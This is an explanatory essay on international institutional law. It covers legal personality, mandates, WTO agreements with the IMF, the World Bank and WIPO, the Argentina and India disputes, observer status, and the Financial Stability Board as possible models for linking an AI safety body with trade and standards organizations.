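# How an AI safety body can link formally with trade and standards organizations

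## What a formal link between international bodies consists of

A formal link between two international bodies is a written arrangement that sets out how they deal with each other, including who may attend whose meetings and which documents they exchange. Some links also oblige governments to take account of rules that one of the bodies wrote. The World Trade Organization (WTO), the United Nations agencies and the large standards bodies (organizations that write technical standards) have made many such links since the 1940s. Some are a pair of letters between the heads of two secretariats, and others are treaty clauses.

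An AI safety body here means any international organization, network or panel whose work includes assessing or reducing the risks of AI. Such bodies enter a field where older trade and standards organizations already work. Two AI safety bodies are the network of national AI safety institutes that governments launched in 2024 and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement was signed by states in Shanghai in July 2026. The agreements such a body can make with the WTO or a standards body depend first on whether it can hold legal obligations at all and on what its founders empowered it to do.

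### Legal personality

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. States have it, but it was unclear whether an organization made up of states could have it too until the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal judicial organ, gave its opinion in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). The General Assembly had requested the opinion after a series of attacks on people working for the UN, including the killing of its mediator, Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem in September 1948. It asked whether the UN could itself bring a claim against the state responsible, or whether only the victim's own government could.

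The UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, did not settle whether the UN was an international person, so the judges of the International Court of Justice reasoned from how the UN was set up and what it had done since. The Charter gave the UN its own organs and special tasks. It obliged members to assist the UN and carry out Security Council decisions, gave the organization legal capacity and immunities on their territory, and provided for agreements between the UN and its members. The UN had also become a party to conventions, which makes little sense unless it can hold rights against the other parties. The court concluded that the UN was an international person, "a subject of international law and capable of possessing international rights and duties". The judges added that this did not make it a state, still less a super-state.

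Under the Court's reasoning, the extent of such rights depends on the organization's purposes and functions, whether its founding documents specify or only imply them. The UN could not do its work if every claim required fifty-eight or more foreign ministries to act together, so its members must have given it the capacity to bring claims alone. The same reasoning gives an organization implied powers, which are powers essential to its duties that its founding text does not list.

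The judges were writing about the UN, which they considered the supreme type of international organization at the time. The same method applies to a smaller body, but whether it leads to the same result depends on that body's own founding text and practice. The body needs a founding instrument of some kind, though not necessarily a treaty in the strict sense, since the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on the development of international law, also allows for an organization that rests on some "other instrument".

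An informal network cannot easily form such a link, because its members are government offices and it has no organs of its own that can take on a duty separate from theirs. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986, Centre for International Law text) covers treaties that organizations sign with states or with one another. Under Article 6, an organization's capacity to make treaties comes from its own rules, meaning its founding instruments, the decisions it takes under them and its established practice. The person who signs for it normally needs "full powers", a document from the competent organ. If somebody signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect until the organization confirms it. A network with no treaty-making rules and no competent organ can neither issue the document nor confirm the signature. Its chair can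 sign a statement of intent, but each government has to sign a binding agreement for itself, and a government that chooses not to sign is outside the arrangement.

The 1986 Convention is not in force. It needs the consent of 35 states and has 32. The September 2025 copy of the United Nations treaty record lists 44 parties, but twelve of them are organizations, which do not count toward the 35. Lawyers still use the Convention's text as the standard statement of the rules, and they regard much of it as customary law.

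### The limit that a mandate sets

A body with legal personality can sign an agreement, but the agreement can only cover matters within the body's mandate, meaning the purposes and powers that its founding text gives it. The best authority on this limit is a case in which the International Court of Justice refused to answer the question put to it.

In May 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court found that it could not give the opinion, by a vote of eleven to three recorded in the United Nations' summary, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996). A UN agency can obtain an opinion only if it is authorized to ask,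 the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO met the first two conditions but not the third.

On the third, the judges examined the 22 subparagraphs of the WHO's constitution that list its functions. They accepted that the WHO may deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health and take preventive measures. But people suffer the same injuries whether or not the weapon's use was lawful, so nothing the WHO has to do depends on the answer to its question. The judges then stated the general rule that international organizations, unlike states, have no general competence. Their founders give them powers to promote particular common interests, and those interests limit the powers. The Court calls this the "principle of speciality". The judges also found that the WHO had no implied power to address the legality of weapons, because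 such a power was not a necessary implication of its purposes.

A further argument was based on the structure of the UN system as a whole. The Charter gives the UN general powers and places it above "specialized agencies", each with powers over a single sector, and relationship agreements coordinate them. Under that scheme, the WHO's responsibilities are limited to public health, while the use of force and disarmament are the UN's responsibility.

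The Court rejected two arguments that matter to anyone drafting a link between organizations. The first was that the WHO's assembly had adopted the request by the proper majority. The Court replied that a correct vote cannot validate an act outside the organization's powers. The second was that the UN General Assembly had welcomed the request, but the Court did not accept that this confirmed the WHO's competence. If neither an ordinary vote of an organization's members nor a supportive resolution from another body can enlarge its mandate, an agreement with another organization probably can't either. An AI safety body that signs an agreement with the WTO would therefore gain no power over trade that its founders withheld.

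The opinion has limited reach because it is advisory and concerned only the right to put questions to the Court. Its argument from the UN system applies to bodies inside that system, so an AI safety body outside the UN would face only the principle of speciality. That principle leaves considerable room, since nobody in the Court's majority denied that the WHO could study the effects of nuclear weapons on people. By analogy, a body with a mandate over AI risk could study how trade rules affect the safety of AI products, but it could not rule on whether a given import ban was lawful.

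### Seven instruments

Within these limits organizations choose among seven instruments. They run, very roughly, from the weakest to the strongest:

- An exchange of letters records an understanding between two secretariats, and usually obliges them to no more than good faith.
- A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation. The parties undertake to consult and to plan joint work, as a rule without any legal duty.
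- Liaison obliges a standards committee to let an outside organization see drafts, comment and contribute text, but not vote.
- Observer status obliges the host to admit the other body to certain meetings and sometimes to let it speak, again without a vote.
- A relationship agreement binds both organizations to consult, attend each other's meetings and share information on fixed terms.
- A joint body obliges two parent organizations to run a common committee or commission and to pass an agreed subject through it.
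- A treaty reference is a clause in one treaty that gives legal effect to standards written by another body. It obliges the states that are parties to the treaty to use those standards, or to justify departing from them, in whatever terms the clause lays down.

The last of these, a treaty reference, changes what governments must do. The first six regulate how organizations treat one another, and a government could ignore all of them without breaking any promise of its own. A treaty reference also requires no agreement between the two organizations, because the states that write the treaty include it themselves.

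An agreement's title is a poor guide to how strongly it binds the parties. Under the 1986 Convention, a written agreement governed by international law is a treaty "whatever its particular designation", and an exchange of letters qualifies if both sides meant it to bind them. *Approval of Agreements* (2017), a paper from the secretariat of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, copyright and similar rights, includes two agreements whose titles could mislead. The one with a parliamentary assembly of post-Soviet states is called a "Cooperation Agreement" but provides that it is not an international treaty and creates no rights or obligations under international law. The one with the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) is called only a "Memorandum of Understanding", but it has numbered articles, a clause on disputes and a three-month notice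 period for termination, and it contains no such disclaimer.

This kind of confusion is common enough that the International Law Commission has taken it up. In June 2026, Rolf Einar Fife presented five draft conclusions on non-binding international agreements on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee (Fife 2026). According to ICLRC, a Russian center for research in international law, the Commission wants to help states and other users distinguish such agreements from treaties and does not intend to turn them into treaties.

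### Who has to approve

The head of an organization usually signs its agreements but seldom decides on them alone. Under Article 13(1) of WIPO's founding convention, for example, the Director General concludes any general agreement on working relations with another intergovernmental organization (a body that states create by treaty, with its own legal personality and organs). The Coordination Committee, a committee of member states, must approve the text first. The 2017 paper presented six texts to that committee: four memoranda, the cooperation agreement and a joint declaration on electronic commerce. Even the text that disclaimed all legal force went through the same procedure.

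The other party may have quite different approval rules. ECOWAS's treaty authorizes the President of its Commission to conclude cooperation agreements and report to the Council of Ministers. So while WIPO's member governments had to vote on the memorandum beforehand, ECOWAS needed only the Commission President's decision and a report to ministers.

Relationship agreements between the UN and its specialized agencies have the most demanding approval process. Under Article 63 of the UN Charter, the Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of elected member states, enters into the agreement, and the General Assembly must approve it. The agency's members also take part in the decision. The General Assembly approved the WHO's agreement in November 1947, and the World Health Assembly, which represents the WHO's members, approved it in July 1948.

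An AI safety body therefore cannot arrange a link just by getting its own members to agree. The other organization's committee for approving agreements may include governments that never joined the safety body, and if that committee works by consensus, any one of them may be able to hold up the agreement.

### The WTO, ISO, IEC and ITU

The WTO administers the treaties that set rules for trade in goods and services and for intellectual property. It also gives governments a place to negotiate new rules and a procedure for settling disputes. Its more than 160 members are states and separate customs territories, which run their own trade policy whether or not they are states. Hong Kong and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei) are members, and so is the European Union, alongside its own member countries. Companies cannot join, so a firm with a complaint must persuade a government to bring the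 case.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes voluntary technical standards for most of industry, from screw threads to information security management. It is a private association under Swiss law, not an intergovernmental organization, and its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are government agencies, and others, like the American National Standards Institute, are private non-profits. Companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards, but these experts take part through their national body, which casts the vote.

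The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, does similar work for electrical and electronic technology and is also an association under Swiss law. Each country has one national committee, in which manufacturers, users, regulators and test laboratories may take part. ISO and the IEC share a joint committee for information technology, which produces their AI standards.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN specialized agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and writes standards for telecommunications. States are its full members. Companies and universities can join its technical sectors, where they take part in drafting but have no vote at the conferences that adopt treaties. Jianyun Huang, a researcher at Sun Yat-sen University's law school, writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that study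 groups of officials and industry members produce Recommendations, which gain authority in practice when national regulators write them into their own rules. Huang concludes that technical organizations of this type can make recommendations but not binding rules. That is true of the Recommendations but not of everything the ITU produces, since its Radio Regulations are a treaty that binds its member states.

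These differences in membership affect the legal form a link can take. The WTO and the ITU are intergovernmental organizations, so they can be parties to a treaty. ISO and the IEC fall outside the 1986 Convention's definition, so a link with either needs another legal form. The organizations also have different members. Taiwan belongs to the WTO but not the ITU, and a ministry that represents its country in one organization may have little influence over the private standards institute that votes in another.

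### A new central body, or better links among the old ones

Supporters of international AI oversight disagree about whether it requires a new organization. Huang proposes a treaty-based body that he also calls WAICO, though his proposal is separate from the charter of the actual organization. He argues that separate national rules let developers move to the weakest jurisdiction, put conflicting demands on companies that work in several countries, and leave gaps that no regulator covers. Existing bodies with general mandates, in his view, lack the technical knowledge to judge how a model reaches its decisions. His main argument is that an international body must set testing protocols, collect incident reports and monitor compliance, and he thinks that only a treaty can make this work binding. He concedes that the nuclear precedent is slow, since the statute of the International Atomic Energy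 Agency took many years to conclude and its members' differing interests often lead to deadlock. He therefore proposes starting with a framework convention and adding protocols later, so that obligations can expand as states agree to more.

The best short statement of the other side is in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review that covers forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies but first sets out the alternatives. One is to adapt existing bodies. The ITU and the UN agencies for shipping and civil aviation already work on AI, and the field is crowded, so the sensible course on this view is "decentralized but coordinated" work among them. On feasibility, the review warns that proposals modeled on organizations founded decades ago tend to underestimate how much has changed. States now often prefer to extend old norms or adapt old institutions, and the United States has moved toward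 non-binding agreements in place of treaties. The review still focuses on new bodies because they might respond better to the novelty and stakes of advanced AI. It predates WAICO, whose founding shows that at least some states will still join a new organization.

The feasibility argument seems to me the stronger of the two on timing, and Huang's the stronger on substance.

Existing organizations can start linking with each other at once, because they already have members and staff. But the 1996 opinion is a reason not to rely entirely on these links. If none of the organizations has a mandate to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, agreements among them cannot create one, and their members would have to amend a founding text to add it.

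The same opinion limits what a central body could take over. A new treaty can give its organization powers over safety testing, but it cannot transfer to it the WTO's handling of disputes, the ITU's allocation of frequencies or the work of ISO's drafting committees. Each body's own members decide where that work is done. *International AI Institutions* lists an intermediate design among its open questions, in which one or more new institutions would steer the AI work of many others. Such an institution would depend on links from the start. Suppose it found a model unsafe and a government banned imports of products containing that model. The WTO would still judge whether the ban was lawful under trade rules, and it could take the finding into account only as far as WTO law, or a link approved by WTO members, allowed.

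## The WTO's agreements with the IMF and the World Bank

The WTO's closest formal links are with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The IMF monitors exchange rates and lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank lends to poorer countries for development. The WTO has a relationship agreement with each. An older treaty clause, from the 1940s, links the WTO more strongly to the IMF by requiring governments to accept certain IMF findings when they apply trade rules. Two trade disputes in the late 1990s showed how much weight WTO law gives to an IMF commitment or finding.

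### Where the authority comes from

Governments designed the IMF and the World Bank in 1944, and after the war they negotiated a charter for an International Trade Organization to work alongside them. The United States Congress did not ratify the charter, so for almost fifty years trade rules rested on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty with only a provisional organization to support it. *Fulfilling the Marrakesh Mandate on Coherence* (Auboin 2007) describes two of the grievances that trade negotiators had against their colleagues in finance by the 1980s. Large swings in exchange rates threatened to cancel out the tariff cuts under negotiation, and indebted countries could not earn the money to repay their loans while importing countries kept their goods out.

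The governments that founded the WTO in 1994 put this concern into its charter. Under Article III:5 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the WTO "shall cooperate, as appropriate" with the IMF and the World Bank to make global economic policy-making more coherent. This wording makes cooperation a duty but leaves its extent to the members.

Article V covers the WTO's relations with other organizations. Its first paragraph requires the General Council, in which all WTO members sit, to make appropriate arrangements for cooperation with intergovernmental organizations whose responsibilities relate to the WTO's. Its second paragraph allows, but does not require, the Council to make arrangements with non-governmental organizations. An intergovernmental AI safety body such as WAICO would come under the first paragraph if WTO members agreed that its responsibilities related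 to the WTO's. A private association such as ISO fits more naturally under the second.

In a separate declaration on coherence, ministers invited the WTO's Director-General to work out with the heads of the IMF and the World Bank what form cooperation would take. They required it to respect each institution's mandate, confidentiality rules and decision-making autonomy. It also had to avoid "cross-conditionality", in which, for example, the IMF would lend to a country only if that country carried out its WTO obligations. Developing countries feared this most, since a government in a financial crisis can hardly refuse its lender.

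### A year of bargaining over seats

In April 1995 the IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments, authorized its staff to open talks with the WTO based on the IMF's *Guidelines/Framework for Fund Staff Collaboration with the New World Trade Organization* (1995). The two organizations then took about a year to settle the main terms. Memos and letters in the World Bank's *President Wolfensohn* (1996), a declassified archive folder, explain the delay. The WTO wanted to attend every Executive Board meeting that touched on trade, including meetings about a single country's loan program. The IMF wanted to attend some WTO meetings that WTO members preferred to keep closed.

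In March 1996 Renato Ruggiero, the WTO's Director-General, wrote to James Wolfensohn, the president of the World Bank, to ask for help. He complained of an "impossibly slow negotiation" and thought parts of the IMF's latest reply were arrogant. He also objected to the IMF's draft preamble, which cited only the legal provisions of the two founding treaties. He thought this narrowed the whole agreement, and he wanted the preamble to cite the ministers' declaration on coherence.

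A World Bank official, Masood Ahmed, briefed Wolfensohn on the problem and suggested that he ask Ruggiero, in return, to approach certain governments. These governments were pressing Ruggiero in Geneva for more access to the IMF and the Bank, while their representatives on the two boards in Washington took a different position. Trade ministries usually speak for a country in Geneva and finance ministries in Washington, so a government can easily hold both positions at once. An AI safety body would probably face the same difficulty, with a technology ministry representing a country on its council and a trade ministry representing it at the WTO.

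Under the compromise of April 1996, WTO staff could attend any IMF Board discussion of general or regional trade policy. They could attend other discussions, including those about single countries, only if the IMF thought their presence would be of particular interest for cooperation and invited them. World Bank officials doubted that their Board would offer more than the IMF's had, so they sought the same terms.

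### What the two agreements provide

Approval took another seven months. The General Council approved both texts in November 1996 (*Decision Adopted by the General Council Concerning Agreements*, reprinted by the IMF), and the Executive Boards of the IMF and the World Bank also gave their approval. The heads of the WTO and the IMF signed their agreement in Singapore in December (IMF 1996), and the agreement with the World Bank followed in April 1997.

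The agreements let IMF and World Bank staff observe most WTO councils and committees, except the budget committee. WTO members were more careful about admitting them to the Dispute Settlement Body, where all members sit to set up panels and adopt rulings. Under the General Council's decision, the IMF may send an observer when the Dispute Settlement Body considers "matters of jurisdictional relevance to the IMF". For its other meetings, the Director-General may propose to the chair that IMF staff attend. World Bank officials had wanted automatic admission to the Dispute Settlement Body too, but the decision gives the Bank no standing invitation.

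Both sides limit the documents they share. The IMF gives the WTO Secretariat its staff reports on the economies of countries that belong to both organizations or are applying to join the WTO, but only if the country consents. It also informs the WTO when its Board makes a decision about a member's restrictions on foreign payments. According to Auboin, the WTO received such decisions for four countries in 2006. The WTO gives IMF and World Bank staff access to its database of tariffs and trade, but the two institutions receive only the final reports of dispute panels, not the papers that governments submit.

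Much of this material is confidential. The IMF's country reports, for example, are only for the WTO Secretariat's use. The Secretariat may draw on them when it prepares a review of a country's trade policy, but it cannot give them to other delegations.

The agreements provide for consultation at two levels. The heads of the organizations consult on coherence, and the staffs consult on their daily work. The Director-General must submit any conclusions the heads reach to the General Council for approval, and must also consult WTO members on the agreements at least twice a year. The General Council added a rule that "the WTO" means its decision-making bodies wherever the agreements use the term without naming the Secretariat. The Secretariat therefore cannot carry out a duty that the text places on "the WTO" on its own.

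The provision on conflicts is the weakest. Under paragraph 10 of the IMF agreement, IMF staff and the WTO Secretariat are to consult when a measure under discussion with a common member might be inconsistent with that member's obligations to the other organization. But the agreement has no rule for resolving disagreements between them or for deciding which obligation prevails. The Secretariat could not rule on the matter anyway, because only the members may adopt authoritative interpretations of the WTO agreements. It can warn IMF staff that a proposed tax looks doubtful under trade law, and the government then has to decide what to do.

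Economists have disagreed about whether the agreements were worth the trouble. Alan Winters, who helped write the World Bank's briefings in 1996, argued in 2001 that they were largely unnecessary. In his experience, quoted by Auboin, Bank and GATT staff had already cooperated closely and informally. Writing the rules down raised questions of jurisdiction that nobody had needed to answer before. Because the WTO required consensus and the Bank and IMF required something close to it, the text contained little more than what everyone could accept.

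Auboin, a WTO official, disagrees, citing ten years of practice. IMF staff tended to look more closely at the trade policies of the four largest trading economies in years when the WTO did not review them. In 2004 the IMF created the Trade Integration Mechanism, which supports countries that lose export income or face higher food bills because of trade liberalization elsewhere. Bangladesh, the Dominican Republic and Madagascar had used it by mid-2006. He also reports no cases of cross-conditionality in that decade.

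Auboin's evidence supports the claim that the staffs worked together a good deal, but not that the agreements caused this cooperation, and Winters never denied that they cooperated. Auboin also reports the economist Sylvia Ostry's finding that one country made different commitments under its IMF and World Bank program from those it made in the WTO's financial services negotiations in the same period. If she is right, consultation between staffs did not prevent the kind of inconsistency that the coherence mandate was supposed to reduce.

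### The duty to accept the IMF's findings

GATT Article XV:2 is much stronger. The WTO must "consult fully" with the IMF whenever it deals with problems of monetary reserves, balances of payments or foreign exchange arrangements. It must then accept the IMF's findings of statistical and other facts on those subjects, and the IMF's determination of whether a country's exchange measures comply with the IMF's treaty.

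GATT permits countries to restrict imports to protect their reserves, the foreign currency and gold they use to pay for imports and debts, under certain conditions. One condition is that reserves are very low or in serious decline. When WTO members make their final decision, they have a further duty to accept the IMF's determination of whether a country meets that condition.

The clause dates from 1947. When the WTO replaced the old GATT arrangements, ministers adopted the *Declaration on the Relationship of the World Trade Organization with the International Monetary Fund*, which kept the clause as the basis of relations with the IMF for trade in goods. The WTO's services agreement has a similar rule for countries that restrict trade in services because of balance-of-payments difficulties.

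WTO members do not have to act on an opinion that IMF staff send to the WTO Secretariat under the 1996 agreement, but under Article XV:2 they cannot replace the IMF's figure for a country's reserves with one of their own. The IMF establishes only the state of the reserves and the meaning of its own treaty. WTO members or panels decide whether the country has broken trade rules.

GATT also covers governments that apply it but do not belong to the IMF. Under Article XV:6, such a government must either join the IMF or conclude a "special exchange agreement" with the other GATT parties, so that it cannot undo its trade commitments through currency controls. In 2001 the heads of the WTO and the IMF were still consulting on the wording of such agreements for countries outside the IMF that wanted to join the WTO.

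Under the General Council's 1996 decision, the IMF can tell a dispute panel whether an exchange measure complies with the IMF's own treaty by writing to the chair of the Dispute Settlement Body, who informs the chair of the panel. The letter stays confidential to the panel and the parties unless the panel decides otherwise. Panels keep their general power, under Article 13 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, to ask any body they consider appropriate for information.

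### Argentina's statistical tax

Argentina charged a 3 percent "statistical tax" on imports, officially to pay for its trade statistics. Under GATT Article VIII, a government may charge importers for such services, but only up to their approximate cost. A percentage tax with no ceiling can easily break this rule, because recording a valuable cargo costs no more than recording a cheap one. The United States complained to the WTO about the tax and about Argentina's duties on textiles, clothing and footwear. The WTO set up a panel on 25 February 1997, according to its newsletter issue *Financial services talks resume* (1997).

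Argentina argued that the tax was part of its commitments to the IMF, which had lent it money on the condition that it improve its public finances. The panel still found a breach, and Argentina appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeals tribunal.

The Appellate Body upheld the finding in March 1998. Its members could not tell from the record whether Argentina's memorandum with the IMF was legally binding. Argentina had also not shown an irreconcilable conflict between the memorandum and Article VIII, and presumably it could have raised the revenue through another tax. The Appellate Body found nothing in the 1996 agreement, or in the ministers' declarations on coherence and on relations with the IMF, that gave commitments to the IMF priority over Article VIII. The agreement did not change WTO members' obligations, and it had no substantive rule for resolving conflicts between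 WTO and IMF obligations.

Argentina had also complained that the panel did not consult the IMF. The Appellate Body replied that Article XV:2 requires consultation only on reserves, balances of payments and exchange arrangements, and that the statistical tax did not concern any of these. The panel could have used its general power to ask the IMF about the memorandum, which might have been useful, but it had no duty to do so. Argentina later agreed with the United States to cut the tax to 0.5 percent.

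Deborah Siegel, of the IMF's legal department, wrote that discussions of the IMF's relationship with the WTO, including recent disputes, reflected misunderstandings about the legal nature of IMF activities. The status of a loan program is a likely example. Under the IMF's guidelines on lending conditions, its arrangements with borrowers are not international agreements, so a government that misses a target may lose access to the rest of the loan but has not broken a treaty. On that understanding, Argentina had no legal obligation to the IMF that could conflict with its WTO obligation, however strong the financial pressure may have been.

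### India's import restrictions

In the second dispute, a panel used the IMF's evidence on a subject where the IMF had clear expertise. India restricted imports in 2,714 tariff categories and defended this under GATT Article XVIII:B, which lets developing countries limit imports to protect their reserves. In 1997 a WTO committee reviewed the restrictions with the IMF, which considered them no longer necessary. According to the WTO newsletter, Australia, the European Communities, Japan, New Zealand and the United States looked forward to a detailed plan from India to phase them out. India proposed to do so over several years, but the United States considered this too slow and obtained a panel in November 1997.

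The panel sent the IMF a list of questions. The IMF answered that India's reserves stood at 25.1 billion dollars on 21 November 1997, while about 16 billion would have been adequate. It said that India faced neither a serious decline in reserves nor the threat of one, and could manage its external position with ordinary macroeconomic policy. In April 1999 the panel, citing both the IMF and India's central bank, found that the state of the reserves did not justify the restrictions.

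India argued on appeal that the panel had delegated its judicial task to the IMF. The Appellate Body rejected this in August 1999. The panel had given the IMF's views considerable weight, but it had assessed them critically and considered other evidence before reaching its own conclusion. India removed the remaining restrictions by April 2001.

The panel questioned the IMF under its general power to seek information, not under Article XV:2. It left open whether Article XV:2 requires panels, and not only the WTO's political bodies, to consult the IMF and accept its answer. The case is therefore good evidence that a WTO panel will listen to a competent outside organization, but weaker evidence about how far it must defer to one.

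Argentina argued that its commitment to the IMF justified breaking WTO rules, but no clause supported this. In India's case, the IMF's finding about reserves helped decide whether a condition already in the trade rules had been met. An AI safety body's finding that a product was dangerous might help a government in a similar way, if the trade rule made danger relevant. But central banks can count reserves, and economists have at least rough measures of how much is enough. Governments would probably hesitate to accept an outside body's findings on AI risk in advance, because the methods are newer and experts disagree more.

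### Observer status and the members who can block it

Most intergovernmental organizations have no agreement like the IMF's and have to apply for observer status under guidelines the WTO adopted in 1996. An applicant writes to the council or committee it wants to attend, and the members consider the nature of its work, its membership, how many WTO members belong to it, and whether it would admit the WTO in return. An observer can speak if the chair invites it, normally after the members, but it has no automatic right to circulate papers or make proposals.

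Organizations apply to each body separately, so admission to one does not give them access to the others. This practice predates the WTO. In July 1984 the World Bank already attended sessions of the full GATT membership, but it still had to request a place at the smaller GATT Council by letter (GATT, *World Bank*, 1984). By 2009, according to the WTO, around 140 organizations were observers in at least one WTO body.

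The members decide by consensus, which means that no member present formally objects. A single government can therefore keep an organization out.

The best-known example is the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty on conservation and the sharing of benefits from genetic resources. The secretariat observes the WTO's Committee on Trade and Environment. Since about 2000, it has also sought a place in the council that oversees the WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS. That council discusses patents on plants and other living material, which are relevant to the Convention. WTO members have repeatedly failed to agree on the request. The main opponent has been the United States, which signed the Convention but never ratified it.

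The IMF and the World Bank have met the same obstacle despite their agreements. Both asked to observe the Trade Negotiations Committee, which WTO members set up in 2001 to run the Doha Round trade talks. Their requests were still pending when Auboin wrote in 2007, although the heads of both institutions had raised the matter with the WTO's Director-General. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that differences in governing structure had never been an obstacle to cooperation. The agreements gave the two institutions regular access to the WTO's standing bodies, but evidently not to a new committee in which members were bargaining.

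An AI safety body that wanted to follow the WTO's work would therefore have to choose carefully among the WTO's committees. The committee on technical barriers to trade would be an obvious first choice because it discusses product regulations and standards.

### The agreement with WIPO

The WTO concluded its agreement with WIPO much more easily. Article 68 of TRIPS had given the Council for TRIPS a year from its first meeting to seek arrangements for cooperation with WIPO. The two organizations signed the agreement on 22 December 1995, and it took effect on 1 January 1996.

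The WTO's agreement with WIPO has only five articles, mostly about practical tasks. WIPO gives WTO members access to its collection of intellectual property laws, and the WTO Secretariat sends WIPO copies of the laws that its members notify. WIPO also handles the notices by which governments protect flags and other state emblems against use as trademarks. Each organization offers technical help to developing countries that belong only to the other, on the same terms as to its own members. This last provision deals directly with the problem of differing memberships, and the WTO's agreement with the IMF has no equivalent.

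The stronger connection is again in a treaty, TRIPS, which obliges WTO members to follow most of the substantive rules of the Paris Convention on industrial property and the Berne Convention on copyright, both of which WIPO administers. A country can therefore face a WTO dispute over a rule in a WIPO convention, even if it never joined that convention. Panels may ask WIPO about the background of such rules, as one did in a copyright dispute decided in 2000. But TRIPS has no equivalent of Article XV:2, so a panel does not have to accept WIPO's answer.

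The WTO and WIPO now both discuss AI. Gabriele Gagliani (2021), in *Techno-Economic Governance in the 21st Century*, finds that they have started comparable activities, although WIPO has traditionally given companies and civil society a larger role than the WTO, where governments dominate. He argues that only strict coordination between them can produce an effective international framework for AI, because AI systems depend on both intellectual property rules and trade in data. The 1995 agreement between them would be a modest starting point, because it divides administrative work under rules that governments had already negotiated and gives the two organizations no procedure for writing new ones together.

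## The Financial Stability Board and the standard setters it joins

The WTO negotiated its agreements with the IMF, the World Bank and WIPO one at a time. Financial regulators instead put finance ministries, central banks, international lenders and the committees that write financial standards on a single board, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), where they all work from the same papers. Ten international organizations and committees belong to it, and linking every pair of them would take forty-five agreements.

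Since 2023, several writers on AI have taken the FSB as a model. The FSB has hardly any legal power of its own, so whether an AI version could work depends mostly on what its members could do.

### From a forum to a Swiss association

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, seven large industrial economies, set up the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in February 1999. The Forum first met that April in Washington (Financial Stability Board, 2018). In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the leaders of the G20, a wider group that includes China, India and Brazil, called for the Forum to admit more members. At their London summit in April 2009, they turned it into the FSB and broadened its mandate.

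The members adopted a charter that September and amended it in June 2012. The amended charter commits them to implementing international financial standards and undergoing regular peer reviews (Financial Stability Board, 2012). But under Article 23 it "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", so a finance ministry that breaks these commitments does not break the law, though it may be embarrassed in front of its peers.

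The FSB had no legal personality for its first few years. The G20 leaders wanted something more permanent, and in January 2013 the FSB became an association under Swiss law, the same legal form as ISO and the IEC. That month it signed an agreement with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that central banks own and use. The BIS provides the FSB's offices and most of its money. The *FSB Annual Financial Report* (2026) records contributions of 15.2 million Swiss francs in the year to March 2026, including 14.9 million from the BIS. The FSB has no assets, and the about 38 people in its secretariat work under contracts with the BIS or with the institutions that lent them. The agreement's current term ends in January 2028.

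An informal network of AI safety institutes could follow the same path, beginning without legal personality and becoming an association under one country's law when it needed to sign contracts. Parliaments would not have to ratify a treaty. Like ISO, the network could then make agreements, though not treaties under the 1986 Convention.

### Who sits on the board

The FSB's members come from 24 countries and territories and the European Union. Most send more than one institution, usually a finance ministry, a central bank and a market regulator. Four international financial institutions are also members: the IMF, the World Bank, the BIS and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does research and sets policy standards for mostly rich countries.

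The remaining six members are specialist bodies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards for banks, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) for securities markets, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors for insurers. The others are the board that writes international accounting standards and two committees of central bankers, one on payment systems and one on the global financial system.

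Representatives of all these members meet in the Plenary, the FSB's only decision-making body. The FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* gives 59 seats to the jurisdictions, six to the financial institutions and eight to the specialist bodies. A jurisdiction's share depends on the size of its economy and financial markets, so the United States and China have three seats each and Singapore has one. The Plenary decides by consensus, without voting. Any member could in theory block a decision, as at the WTO, but members have less reason to because the decisions aren't binding. The lack of legal rights also makes some problems easier to manage. For example, Russia is still a member, but its authorities have agreed not to take part in meetings for now.

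Three clauses of the charter protect the mandates of the organizations that join:

- The specialist bodies report to the FSB on their work but keep their independence and their existing reporting lines.
- The IMF, the World Bank and the other financial institutions take part only as their own legal frameworks allow.
- The FSB writes standards itself only on subjects that no other standard setter covers or that cut across several sectors.

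The FSB used this last power in 2011, when it adopted the Key Attributes, a standard for closing a failing bank or insurer without a taxpayer bailout. The subject concerns several kinds of financial firm, so no single specialist body covered it.

### One standard, from drafting committee to country review

The *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* show how the members divide the work. The Basel Committee wrote them. The central banks of the G10, a group of rich economies, established the Committee in 1974, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Standard-Setting Bodies in the Compendium*. The principles cover the powers a bank supervisor should have and what it should demand of banks, such as enough capital to absorb losses, but the Committee has no power to make them law. When it last revised them, in 2024, it added, among other things, a measure of capital that doesn't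 depend on how risky a bank's loans are thought to be, because banks and regulators can misjudge risk.

The FSB then endorses the text without rewriting it. *The Compendium of Standards*, the FSB's collection, can include only standards from an internationally recognized body. The FSB designates some of these standards, including the Core Principles, as "key" standards that countries should implement first, depending on their circumstances.

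Each country's parliament has to pass a banking law that lets the supervisor license banks, inspect their books and punish violations. The supervisor then issues detailed rules under that law. Two countries can meet the same principle with quite different statutes.

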